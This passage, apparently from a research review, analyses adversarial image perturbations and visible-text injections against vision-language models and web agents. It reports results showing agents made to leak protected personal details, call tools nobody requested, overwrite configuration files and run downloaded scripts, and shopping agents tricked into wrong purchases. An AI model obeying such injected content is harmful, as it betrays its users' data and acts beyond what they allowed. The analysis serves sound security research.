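The malicious image patches and WebMirage both relied on the weights of the model they attacked. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so an attacker has to build the image using other models and hope it transfers to the target. Whether it does depends mostly on the attacker's goal. Perturbations meant to make a closed model misdescribe a picture now work more than half the time on most of the current models tested, but those meant to make one write an exact command have almost always failed.

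### Building the image on open encoders

A vision-language model usually starts with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. Pictures with similar content get similar features. Developers have published many such encoders, including several versions of CLIP, which OpenAI designed to match pictures with captions.

Suppose an attacker wants a closed model to mistake a photograph of a dog for one of a bus. The attacker takes a real photograph of a bus as the target and perturbs the dog picture until the open encoders give it much the same features as the bus:

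minimise the sum over m of [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x′))], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is the dog picture, x′ is the bus picture and fₘ is the m-th open encoder. The cosine similarity cos is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The closed model does not appear in the formula, so the attacker hopes that that model's encoder, which probably learned from similar pictures, responds to the same faint patterns. Work by Ilyas and colleagues on useful but invisible features gives some reason to expect this. Using several encoders makes it less likely that the perturbation exploits a quirk of only one.

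Some attackers also query the closed model while building the image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) distinguishes this from pure transfer, in which the attacker doesn't use the target model until the attack itself. The paper's method covers up parts of a picture and records how a model's description changes, to estimate where a perturbation would have the most effect. When the target model supplied these descriptions, the attack succeeded in up to 97% of cases on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When an open model supplied them, the best result was 93%. Both figures are maxima, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much queries help. Pure transfer has the advantage of leaving the model's owner no suspicious queries to notice or block.

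### M-Attack and its second version

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Many earlier attacks altered an image so that its features as a whole matched those of a whole target image. M-Attack takes a random crop of both images at every step and moves the features of the altered image's crop closer to those of the target's crop, so it picks up more of the target's details.

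A largely overlapping team found a weakness in this search. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two crops can share most of their pixels and still produce gradients that point in almost unrelated directions. The encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so even a small shift in the crop changes what falls into every patch. As a result, successive steps of the search barely reinforced each other. The paper's attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several crops at each step and adds a few pictures similar to the target as extra guides. The cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2.

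The first three rows of the table come from the February 2026 version of the paper, and the others from a later revision that tested newer models.

| Closed model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
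| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 8% on Claude 4.0 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two sets of tests used different models to judge success, but that is unlikely to explain such large shifts in opposite directions. The companies may have changed their encoders, or the way they prepare images, for reasons unrelated to security.

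These rates use a lenient criterion. A language model compared descriptions of the perturbed picture and the target, and a similarity score of 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success. Zhao and colleagues also used a stricter measure based on a few keywords that people had chosen for each target. On GPT-6 Astra, at least half of the keywords matched in 50% of cases and all of them in 20%. Even on Claude Sonnet 5.5, all the keywords matched in only 48%. The closed model's description often fits the target picture in general but misses its details.

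The attack also needs a fairly large perturbation. All the rates in the table are for a budget of 16/255. On the three GPT-6 models tested, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 44–51% of cases at 8/255 and in at most 20% at 4/255. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick out altered pictures, the participants recognised 42% of those made at 16/255 and 27% of those made at 8/255. An attacker who makes the changes harder to notice will therefore succeed less often.

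Better reasoning about images does not seem to help models resist these attacks much. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons, described the attacker's target in 98% of cases. In one example it marked the centre of the image as uncertain and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the target.

### The October 2026 results

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe an attack that did better than M-Attack-V2 on every closed model they tested. Like M-Attack, it looks beyond the features of the whole picture. It sorts the features of the individual patches into groups and works out which groups in the altered picture correspond to which groups in the target. In simplified form, the mismatch for one encoder is

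[1 − cos(whole picture, whole target)] + λ × Σ Pᵢⱼ (1 − Sᵢⱼ).

Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between group i in the altered picture and group j in the target, Pᵢⱼ is that pair's weight, and λ sets the importance of local details. The weights come from optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. The standard version must match every group, even a patch of background that resembles nothing in the target. Jia and colleagues relaxed this rule for poorly matched groups, because a forced match may exploit a quirk of one encoder.

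They also changed the brightness and colour balance of the altered picture during the search, another use of expectation over transformation. In a test on six closed models, removing these changes reduced average success the most, from 85.5% to 67.5%. Without the matching of local details, it fell to 69.2%.

In August 2026 they tested the finished attack on five newer closed models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures per model and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They built every perturbation on five open models. Each closed model described the perturbed picture and the target in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions, and the attack counted as successful if the score was at least 0.5.

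| Closed model | M-Attack-V2 | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 66.7% |

The criterion is stricter than the one in the M-Attack-V2 paper, which is one reason that attack scores lower here. The two papers' headline rates are therefore not directly comparable.

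The judge is unlikely to have passed many unrelated descriptions. The same team used it to score one earlier attack, with the same kind of target, on six slightly older closed models, and that attack succeeded in only 0.1% of cases.

The attacks scored lower when they were tested on more pictures. On those six older models, the attack averaged 85.5% with 100 pairs but 75.0% with 1,000. M-Attack-V2 also lost about ten percentage points on the larger set. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar drop between 100 and 1,000 pairs, from 60% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Studies with only 100 pairs may therefore somewhat overstate how well the attacks work.

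Jia and colleagues chose several of the attack's settings according to how well they worked on the six older models. A real attacker could do the same only by querying those models first. They did not use the five newer models for tuning, so the average of 66.7% on them is a better estimate of how well pure transfer works.

This is strong evidence that keeping a model's weights secret does not protect it, at least from misperception attacks. The evidence is weaker for agents, because each test gave the model a single small picture, let the attacker alter every pixel, and asked only for a description. An agent sees a whole page, and the attacker may control only one thumbnail on it.

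### Why commands transfer so badly

A misperception attack succeeds if the closed model describes the target in any of thousands of ways, such as "a red bus in a street" or "a double-decker parked in town". A command attack usually has to produce one exact string. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the number of possible outputs explains why targeted attacks on these models transfer less well than attacks on classifiers. A classifier has one possible output per label, while a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible outputs of length L, or about 10⁵¹ for ten tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256.

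That count can't be the whole explanation, because a model describing a bus has the same range of possible outputs. The difficulty also depends on how many of those outputs would satisfy the attacker. Chen and colleagues add that models split text into tokens differently, use different chat formats and follow instructions to different degrees. Any of these differences can make a perturbation fitted to one model's way of writing a command fail on another, but the features of a bus don't depend on them.

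In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues used more than 40 open models to look for images that would make a model comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the model or models they were built for but rarely on any others, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the originals.

Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between models whose training differed only slightly, and between earlier and later versions of one model in training. Optimizing an image against a larger group of models very similar to the target also helped. The models are now old, and a jailbreak differs somewhat from a command attack because a harmful answer can take many forms. Even so, the attack had to change how a model responded to a request, not just what it recognized in the image, and that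 change did not transfer to less similar models.

Han and colleagues found a similar divide with WebMirage, though they defined "similar" more broadly. They built perturbations on one open model and tested them unchanged on others.

| Built on | Tested on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
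| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA 1.6 | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA 1.5 | 4.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |

The first six pairs are upgrades or close variants that largely share image encoders and ways of preparing images. In the other four, where the models are not closely related, the perturbation still made the attacker's command more probable, but usually not enough for the model to choose it. Some of the successes in these four pairs may be accidental, since an agent that abandons its first choice has only a few other items to pick from.

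The high rates within a family seem to conflict with the failure of the malicious image patch on a close relative of the models it was built for. The length of the command may explain part of the difference. The patch had to make the model output dozens of exact tokens, while WebMirage had to control only the few that select an item. The model was also already about to click on something, so WebMirage only had to change which item it chose. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

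### Repeat-After-Me: perturbations against visible text

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison on closed models. They tested each model on 100 questions about images of documents, supplying the image and some background instructions with each question. The attacker could change only the image and had to make the model do something unrelated to the question.

They set the attacker two goals. The first was to extract a particular personal detail from the model's background instructions, which contained invented details and told the model not to reveal them. The second was to make the model call a software tool that it was supposed to call only if the user's request explicitly required it. The call had to have exactly the right name and arguments, in the format that the software would run. It did not count if the model only said that it would call the tool or wrote code to do so.

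Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of images built using gradients. The first came from the 2024 attack on web agents by Wu and colleagues, which uses four versions of CLIP. The second came from CoTTA, an attack by Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) that makes a faint perturbation imitate the features of written instructions. Chen and colleagues designed the third themselves, using three small open vision-language models and directly maximising the probability of the attacker's text. They did not limit the size of the perturbation in the first and third attacks.

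They also tested two kinds of visible text. The first described the attacker's goal in ordinary language. The second, Repeat-After-Me, contained the words the attacker wanted and an instruction to start the answer with them. The model could then answer the user's question too, so it did not have to choose between the user and the attacker. When the attacker did not know the wording in advance, as with a personal detail, the text included only an opening that the detail would naturally complete.

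If the first version failed, another language model suggested 32 rewordings, a judge scored the responses, and the best rewording became the starting point for the next round. The search could run for up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries. A collection of phrasings that had worked in earlier attacks gave later ones a better start.

| Attack, with success rates for personal details / tool calls | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
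|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation built on CLIP encoders | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CoTTA | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 10% |
| Perturbation built on vision-language models | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Visible text describing the goal | 0% / 0% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 18% |
| Repeat-After-Me | 90% / 47% | 99% / 47% | 99% / 85% |

Repeat-After-Me treated three open models as if their weights were secret. It extracted the personal detail in 82–100% of cases and triggered the tool call in 85–100%.

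The zeros are more informative because two of the attacks had no limit on how much they could change the pixels, so allowing larger changes would not have helped. But the third attack used only three small models, and Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that a larger group of models more similar to the target might do better. An attacker can't assemble such a group for a closed model without knowing which models resemble it.

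CoTTA tries to turn a command attack into a misperception attack. If a closed model can mistake a dog for a bus, it might also mistake a photograph for a page of instructions and follow them. This worked in 10% of the tool-call tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost never elsewhere. But a model that ignores a visible instruction is unlikely to obey a faint imitation of it, and visible descriptions of the goal succeeded only 18% of the time on the same model. An attacker could combine CoTTA with the more effective wording of Repeat-After-Me, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. The imitation would have to be accurate enough for the model to read exact names and arguments, and the keyword results for M-Attack-V2 suggest that current methods rarely transfer that much detail.

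Most of Repeat-After-Me's success on the best-protected models came from adapting to their responses. In the tool-call tests, phrasings from the collection worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in 6% of cases before adaptation and 47% after. The rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro rose less, from 75% to 85%. Successful searches took a median of 17 rounds on Claude Opus 4.7, 12 on GPT-5.5 and one on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

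Access to the model therefore still matters, but only the kind that any customer has. An attacker can also practise on a different model. Text refined on Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker kept the same model but moved the text to a different document with a different question, the rates were 30% and 56%.

The text had to be legible for the attack to work on two of the models. When the text's background nearly matched the colour of the page, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

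Chen and colleagues also tried the attack on a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, connected to a public chat channel. The attacker, an untrusted member of the channel, could send a message and an image, and tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files without writing anything else. An adaptive attack using messages alone succeeded in 0% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With an image added, the rates were 90% and 100%. The team then used one of these images with a message to make a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro download and run a script.

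The main tests favoured the attacker in one respect, by supplying the image in the user's message. Some agents instead receive images as tool output, and Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well there because models are trained to give tool output less authority.

### When a misperception is enough

An attacker who wants to read a user's private data needs something like a command, but a dishonest seller may only need to make the model misperceive a product. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a leather backpack, and the seller's backpack is nylon. If a perturbed photograph makes the model see leather, the agent may buy the wrong backpack while doing exactly what the user asked. The seller doesn't need to know how the agent numbers the items, what format its commands take or which tools it has, because the agent handles those details itself.

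The chance of a sale is then roughly

P(sale) = P(the model sees leather) × P(the agent chooses this backpack, given that it does).

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent misperceives the picture 60% of the time. If it then chooses at random between this backpack and one other that seems suitable, the seller succeeds in 30% of cases. If the user asked for the cheapest leather backpack and the seller has set the lowest price, the rate could approach 60%. The seller also has to make sure the rest of the listing doesn't contradict the picture, since an agent that reads "nylon" in the description may trust the text over the picture.

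Wu, Koh and colleagues tested attacks of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (2024). They ran web agents on simulated websites, using GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could read images. The attacker could alter one picture, such as a product photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256 of the full range. In some tasks the attacker tried to give the agent a false impression of an item, and in others to make it pursue a different goal.

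The result depended on how the agent processed images. Some agents used a small open model to caption each picture, then gave the caption to GPT-4V along with the screenshot. Attacking this captioner, whose weights the attacker had, achieved the attacker's goal in 75% of cases. Without the captioner, a perturbation built on several versions of CLIP still succeeded in 21% of cases. The rate rose to 43% when GPT-4V wrote its own captions first, probably because the agent then relied on captions that put the misperception into words.

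So as early as 2024, an attacker could use a perturbation to influence a closed agent's actions without the main model's weights. This doesn't contradict the zero success rates that Chen and colleagues recorded for the CLIP-based version of the attack, because they used newer models and tried to cause actions that misreading a document wouldn't lead to, such as calling an unrelated tool. Giving the model a false impression helps an attacker only if the model, acting on that impression to carry out the user's request, does what the attacker wants.

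The newer transfer attacks are much stronger than those of 2024, at least at changing how models describe pictures. When Jia and colleagues reran several older methods on their six closed models, M-Attack averaged 34.8%, compared with 75.0% for their own method. It's reasonable to expect higher rates on shopping agents too, but we don't know how much of the improvement would carry over to a crowded page, because Jia and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested descriptions of single pictures. Even with full access to the weights, WebMirage did much worse when its picture filled only 2% of the screenshot. Recompression by the shop may be less of a problem for attackers. In one test by Jia and colleagues, standard JPEG compression lowered the average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

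### When the agent's weights are public

Anyone can download the weights of an agent built on an open-weight model. If the agent's software is also public, an attacker can rebuild the whole system and test an image before using it. Han and colleagues had this situation in mind when they gave WebMirage white-box access. Command attacks transfer poorly between model families, but that doesn't protect these agents, because the attacker can develop the attack on the same model the agent uses.

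Developers often adapt an open model before they use it, but the results within model families suggest that this doesn't change the model enough to stop the attack. WebMirage kept success rates above 80% on all six upgraded or modified versions in the table, although the failed malicious image patch shows that a close relationship between models does not guarantee transfer. By the same logic, a company that publishes a small model with the same image encoder as its closed one could be giving attackers a good substitute for the closed model.

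The attacker still has to know, or guess, which model an agent uses. A seller who puts one picture on a public page can't tailor it to each visitor, so the same picture would reach agents built on many different models, perhaps most of them closed. A command attack would work only on agents whose models are related to the ones used to build it. Including several popular open models in the search makes the attack work on more models, as it did for the malicious image patches, but takes more computation. This is less of a problem for a misperception attack, since one picture can fool models from several companies.

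Open components can also expose a closed agent. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V's weights were secret, but the agent was most vulnerable when a small open model captioned images for it. A developer who adds an open captioner to save money or improve accuracy gives attackers white-box access to part of the agent. Attackers can then use the same attack to manipulate anything the main model accepts from that part without checking.

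## Whether any attacker needs the change to be invisible

Perturbations that fool closed models usually have a budget of about 16/255, which some people notice. How much this matters to an attacker depends on who looks at the picture and what they could compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who needed an indistinguishable change, but they accepted that one might turn up. Two cases that don't involve agents come close to needing one. Ad networks have a reason to alter ads so that visual ad blockers miss them, and artists alter their work to stop image generators from learning from it.

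### Advertisements that slip past visual blockers

Most ad blockers recognise ads by their web addresses and the code of the page, so websites keep changing the code. Facebook repeatedly scrambled the code behind its "Sponsored" label, which fooled blockers while the label looked the same to users. Some developers responded with visual blockers, which identify ads by how the page looks.

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) defeated all seven of the visual methods they attacked for detecting ads or AdChoices, a small logo that marks ads. Three of the methods used neural networks to examine one frame of a page at a time, and changes of at most 2/255 to 4/255 got ads past them every time. Another network examined whole screenshots. A website could defeat it by laying one almost transparent mask over its pages, and in tests on pages from ten news sites, the network then missed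 every ad. Attackers also have white-box access, because the blocker runs in the user's browser and anyone can download and study it.

Tramèr and colleagues present ad blocking as a counterexample to Gilmer and colleagues' argument. An ad network has to show the ad a client has paid for, so it can't try different ads until one gets past the blocker. It also wants users not to notice any change to the ad.

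The first point is convincing, because the attacker does have to start from a given picture. The second shows only that the ad network would prefer an invisible change. Users have never seen the unaltered ad to compare it with, and anyone who sees an ad already knows that the blocker has failed. The ad only has to look good enough to sell. If invisible changes stopped working, the ad network could try slightly visible ones.

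The AdChoices logo is a better candidate for a case where the change must be invisible. Industry guidelines specify how the logo should look, so people can compare an altered version with the original. Tramèr and colleagues argue that their changes break no rules on deceptive advertising because nobody can see them. But they note that many variants of the logo are in use despite the guidelines, so a slightly odd one would hardly stand out.

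Some of their other attacks don't need to be subtle. A website can detect visitors who use an ad blocker by adding a harmless footer that the blocker mistakes for an ad, which worked on 19 of 20 test pages. A Facebook user can post a picture that makes the blocker hide somebody else's post, and can choose any picture for this.

Ad networks probably had little use for these attacks at the time. The whole-page blocker that the researchers imitated had not yet been released, and Facebook could already evade existing blockers by changing its code.

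### Art that has to look right

Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, add faint perturbations to a digital picture before the artist posts it. Glaze makes it harder for an image generator to learn the artist's style. Nightshade tries to corrupt the training so that the generator associates the style with unrelated concepts. Both tools act when a model trains on the picture, so strictly speaking they poison training data rather than produce adversarial examples. But the artist still has to decide how visible the change can be.

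People downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times in five days, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) put total downloads of both tools at almost nine million. These figures show that small perturbations have a practical use outside research, though not how many artists use the tools regularly.

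Artists want the change to be faint because a visible texture would spoil the picture. They don't need to keep it secret, and some might gain by announcing it. *Nightshade* (2023), which introduced the tool of that name, argues that the tool would still be useful if AI companies learned to detect it, because the companies would then leave the protected pictures out of training. An artist could also accept a slightly visible texture in return for better protection. So artists don't need the change to be invisible either, although their case comes closer than the pirated boxing match, whose viewers put up with cropping and borders.

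The argument that detection would be enough assumes that companies can't remove the perturbation. In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which removes it. Anyone can run the protection tools, so an attacker can make many pairs of protected and unprotected pictures and train a network to isolate the difference. LightShed then subtracts that difference from other protected pictures. The University of Cambridge reported that LightShed detected Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and made the pictures usable for training again.

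Removing the protection from a picture may not require a specially trained network. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used ordinary image generators to redraw protected pictures, and reports better results than a removal method that learned from clean pictures. The makers of Glaze have responded to some attacks. According to the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* page, they changed version 2.1 to resist a new one.

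A company can remove a faint perturbation without making the picture look worse. A large visible mark is harder to remove cleanly, but few artists would want one on their work.

### Who looks at the pictures that agents see

The table applies the categories of Gilmer and colleagues to five of the many places where agents come across pictures. For each, it gives the weakest constraint the attacker could meet and still succeed.

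| Picture | Who might look at it | Could they compare it with an original? | Weakest constraint that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product photo | Shop staff, other shoppers, perhaps the user before paying | Rarely, unless the seller copied a photo used elsewhere | Non-suspicious, and recognisable as the product |
| Advertisement | The ad network's reviewers, visitors to the page | No, because the attacker supplies the only version | Non-suspicious |
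| Social media post | Followers and moderators | Only if the post reuses a familiar picture | Non-suspicious |
| Desktop background | The computer's owner, every day | Not if it is a new download, but yes if it replaces a familiar picture | Non-suspicious for a download, close to indistinguishable for a replacement |
| Emailed document | The recipient, or nobody if an agent handles the mail | Only if the recipient already has a copy | Non-suspicious, or no constraint if nobody looks |

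In every row, the attacker only needs a picture that doesn't look suspicious, at least in the ordinary version of the attack. The exceptions are cases where the attacker alters something the observer already knows, and even these are weak. Someone who can replace the background on another person's computer has access to the machine and may not need the agent's help. Someone who receives an altered copy of a contract will probably compare the wording and ignore a faint texture in the margins.

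Attackers often have even less need to hide the change. Cao and colleagues assumed that users hand a task to the agent and stop watching. In that case, an emailed picture could contain anything. Shop staff and ad reviewers may also rely on software to check most uploads, but the seller can't count on that.

A user who does check an order before paying is more likely to notice that the product is wrong than that its image has been altered. If they asked for a leather backpack, they may notice that this one is nylon, however well the seller has hidden the perturbation.

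Research on agents only partly takes this into account. For WebMirage, Han and colleagues limited the perturbation to keep the altered picture similar to the original, although visitors to the page would not have the original to compare. On shopping sites, doubling the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 32/255 raised the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 98.9%. A seller who only has to avoid suspicion could use the larger budget if the result still passed for a grainy or badly compressed photograph. Finding out whether it would pass requires a test with human viewers, and Han and colleagues published example pictures but no such test.

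### What people notice

Other researchers have tested whether people notice changes of these sizes, though usually under conditions that make the changes easier to spot. For *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered pictures side by side and rated each pair from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (a visible and annoying difference). The average rating was below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and above 2.5 for 16/255 and 32/255. A picture altered at the budget most agent studies use therefore looks clearly worse when the original is next to it.

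In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people one picture of a bird at a time and asked whether someone had altered it. People usually missed changes of 1/255 and 2/255, but they spotted changes of 4/255 more than half the time and 8/255 more than 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that 8/255, a standard limit in the field, may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack.

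That conclusion is a little too strong. The participants had just seen examples of altered and unaltered pictures, and their only task was to look for changes. Each set of 50 pictures also contained the original of every altered bird, so participants could compare the two from memory. In the similar test by Zhao and colleagues, participants missed most of the altered pictures, even at 16/255.

The kind of attack may explain part of this gap. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) tested several attacks at the same budget of 16. Groups of 11 people voted on whether each face was altered, and the majority was right for 55% of faces with one attack and 95% with another. Within that budget, the average change by the paper's measure was 4.4 for the attack that was hardest to spot and 11.6 for the easiest. The hardest to spot also succeeded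 less often, 80% of the time compared with 96%.

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes the common claim that people can't perceive adversarial changes, and points out that an attack leaves visible artefacts when it has to work reliably against a network trained to resist it.

The budgets that work well on agents are not strictly invisible. People who have an original to compare, or who know to look for changes, will often notice 16/255. Shoppers may not, because what people can tell apart depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to find a difference, as Gilmer and colleagues observed. A shopper glancing at a page of thumbnails has little time or motivation. None of these studies tested people who were browsing normally without warning, though that test would matter most for web agents.

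### MIRAGE and the price of stealth

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on web agents that is designed to look ordinary. The attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls only one region of a trusted page, about 300 pixels square. The attack starts with an ordinary picture and uses an image generator to redraw it slightly, so that many of the changes look like natural detail. It then adds a perturbation to the darkest parts of the picture, where people are less likely to see it.

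The researchers tested the attack on 163 tasks from 137 websites, with white-box access to four open models. The attack made the agent describe the attacker's chosen action as its next step in 95.0–98.3% of cases. The agent also selected the right button or link in 70.2–97.2%, depending on the model.

With this much access, making the change harder to see barely lowered the attack's success rate. On one model, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time when it kept to the dark parts and 97.4% when it could perturb the whole region. The less restricted version differed more from the original page, scoring 0.106 instead of 0.068 on LPIPS, a standard estimate of how different two pictures look to people. Leaving out the image generator lowered the success rate much more, to 73.6%.

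Dai and colleagues also ran a study with 30 people, but it doesn't establish that the attack goes unnoticed, because participants never compared it with a clean page. They saw two attacked screenshots side by side, one from MIRAGE and one from another method, and had to say which looked malicious. They chose MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the paper's table, although its text gives the number as 8. MIRAGE looked less suspicious than the other methods, which included pop-ups, pasted instructions and noise across the whole screen.

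How well the change is hidden also depends on the picture. Dai and colleagues admit that the changes can be obvious on a plain, light background and advise attackers to choose dark, complex images. Advertisers can easily do that, but sellers often can't because many product photographs have a white background.

Stealth may weaken an attack more when the attacker lacks the model's weights. MIRAGE succeeded in only 10.5% of cases on average when the researchers built it on one model and tested it on another, with 8.4% on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute this partly to a trade-off between stealth and how well an attack transfers between models. Their results give little support for that explanation, because the attack that added noise across the whole screen was far more visible and transferred even less well, at 4.1%. The two attacks differ in many other ways, so the comparison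 doesn't rule out a trade-off either. Measuring transfer for MIRAGE with and without its restriction to dark pixels would have been a better test.

Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence for the trade-off. Their misperception attack on closed models became much less successful when they lowered only the perturbation budget. An attacker with white-box access can therefore often keep the change subtle, while one who relies on transfer probably has to make a change that careful viewers would see.

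### What invisibility buys

A defender of the old research could reply that attackers can benefit from invisibility without needing it, as Gilmer and colleagues conceded. Going unnoticed for longer could help an attacker a lot when thousands of agents visit the altered listing.

Suppose 1,000 agents look at a listing each day. A visible instruction in the photograph works on 80% of them, but moderators remove it after one day, so it affects 800 agents. A perturbation works on only 30% but stays up for 30 days and affects 9,000. In general, a subtle attack with success rate p that lasts D days does better than an obvious one with success rate q that lasts d days if

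p × D > q × d.

This advantage depends on how people discover the attack. If moderators find it by looking at the picture, a less visible change lasts longer. But buyers who receive the wrong backpack will complain whatever the photograph looks like. If their complaints bring the listing down after two days, the perturbation affects only 600 agents, and the visible instruction would have been the better choice.

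The agent's behaviour can also attract attention. An attack that made agents buy a backpack for people who had asked for a lamp would not last long. WebMirage largely avoids this problem. Han and colleagues found that agents chose the attacker's item in only 1.8–3.0% of cases when it was on the page but irrelevant to the request. This selectivity may keep an attack going for longer than a smaller perturbation would.

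Subtlety should also help a picture spread, because people are less likely to share one with instructions to a computer written across it. This would matter for the worm that Aichberger and colleagues imagined, in which agents repost a picture that people also see. But people often share grainy and badly compressed pictures, so the attacker's change could still be visible as long as the picture didn't look suspicious.

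A faint pattern gives a seller some deniability, because the seller can blame it on image compression and a moderator may well accept that. This excuse may be less useful when software checks the image, since LightShed can detect perturbations that people overlook. But the tool that made those perturbations was known in advance, and a seller who built a new attack would be harder to catch.

The reply is strongest on filters. A platform can use text recognition to search uploaded pictures for instructions, and a perturbation contains no readable words. As these filters improve, attackers will have more reason to use perturbations. But a text filter gives them no reason to make the perturbation small, because it would pass a speckled picture at 32/255 as readily as a clean-looking one at 4/255. A filter that searched for unusual noise would give attackers more reason to hide the change, but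 they would have to hide it from software, which could still flag a picture that looks normal to a person.

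## Whether attackers have simpler options

Gilmer and colleagues argued that someone who wants cars to crash would knock over a stop sign rather than perturb it. Similarly, someone who wants to misdirect an agent can write it an instruction in plain words. Attackers have simpler options if such methods take less effort than perturbations and work about as often. There is some evidence of what real attackers do to classifiers, but most of the evidence on agents comes from researchers who tried the simple methods themselves.

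### Phishing pages that troubled a commercial detector

At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) tried to check this by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the research sense or from the use of gradients.

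Apruzzese and colleagues also asked a security company for data from the deep learning system it used to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In one month, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to review them. The researchers examined these pages by hand. Most were unlike anything in the system's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

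*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) explains why phishers alter the pages they copy. A detector can easily catch an exact copy of a bank's login page by comparing it with the original, so a phisher has to change the copy slightly without losing the customer's trust. The altered pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but the phishers seem to have relied on experience instead of optimisation.

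The researchers received these pages because the detector was unsure about them. A well-optimised attack would have made the detector confident that a page was harmless, and no expert would then have reviewed it. The data show that simple tricks cause problems for a modern detector, but they are unlikely to include elaborate attacks.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects intruders in network traffic. It cites Apruzzese and co-authors, rather than new data, for the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It also gives two reasons to expect this: outsiders can't normally query these detectors, and measurements of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely.

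### What access practitioners report

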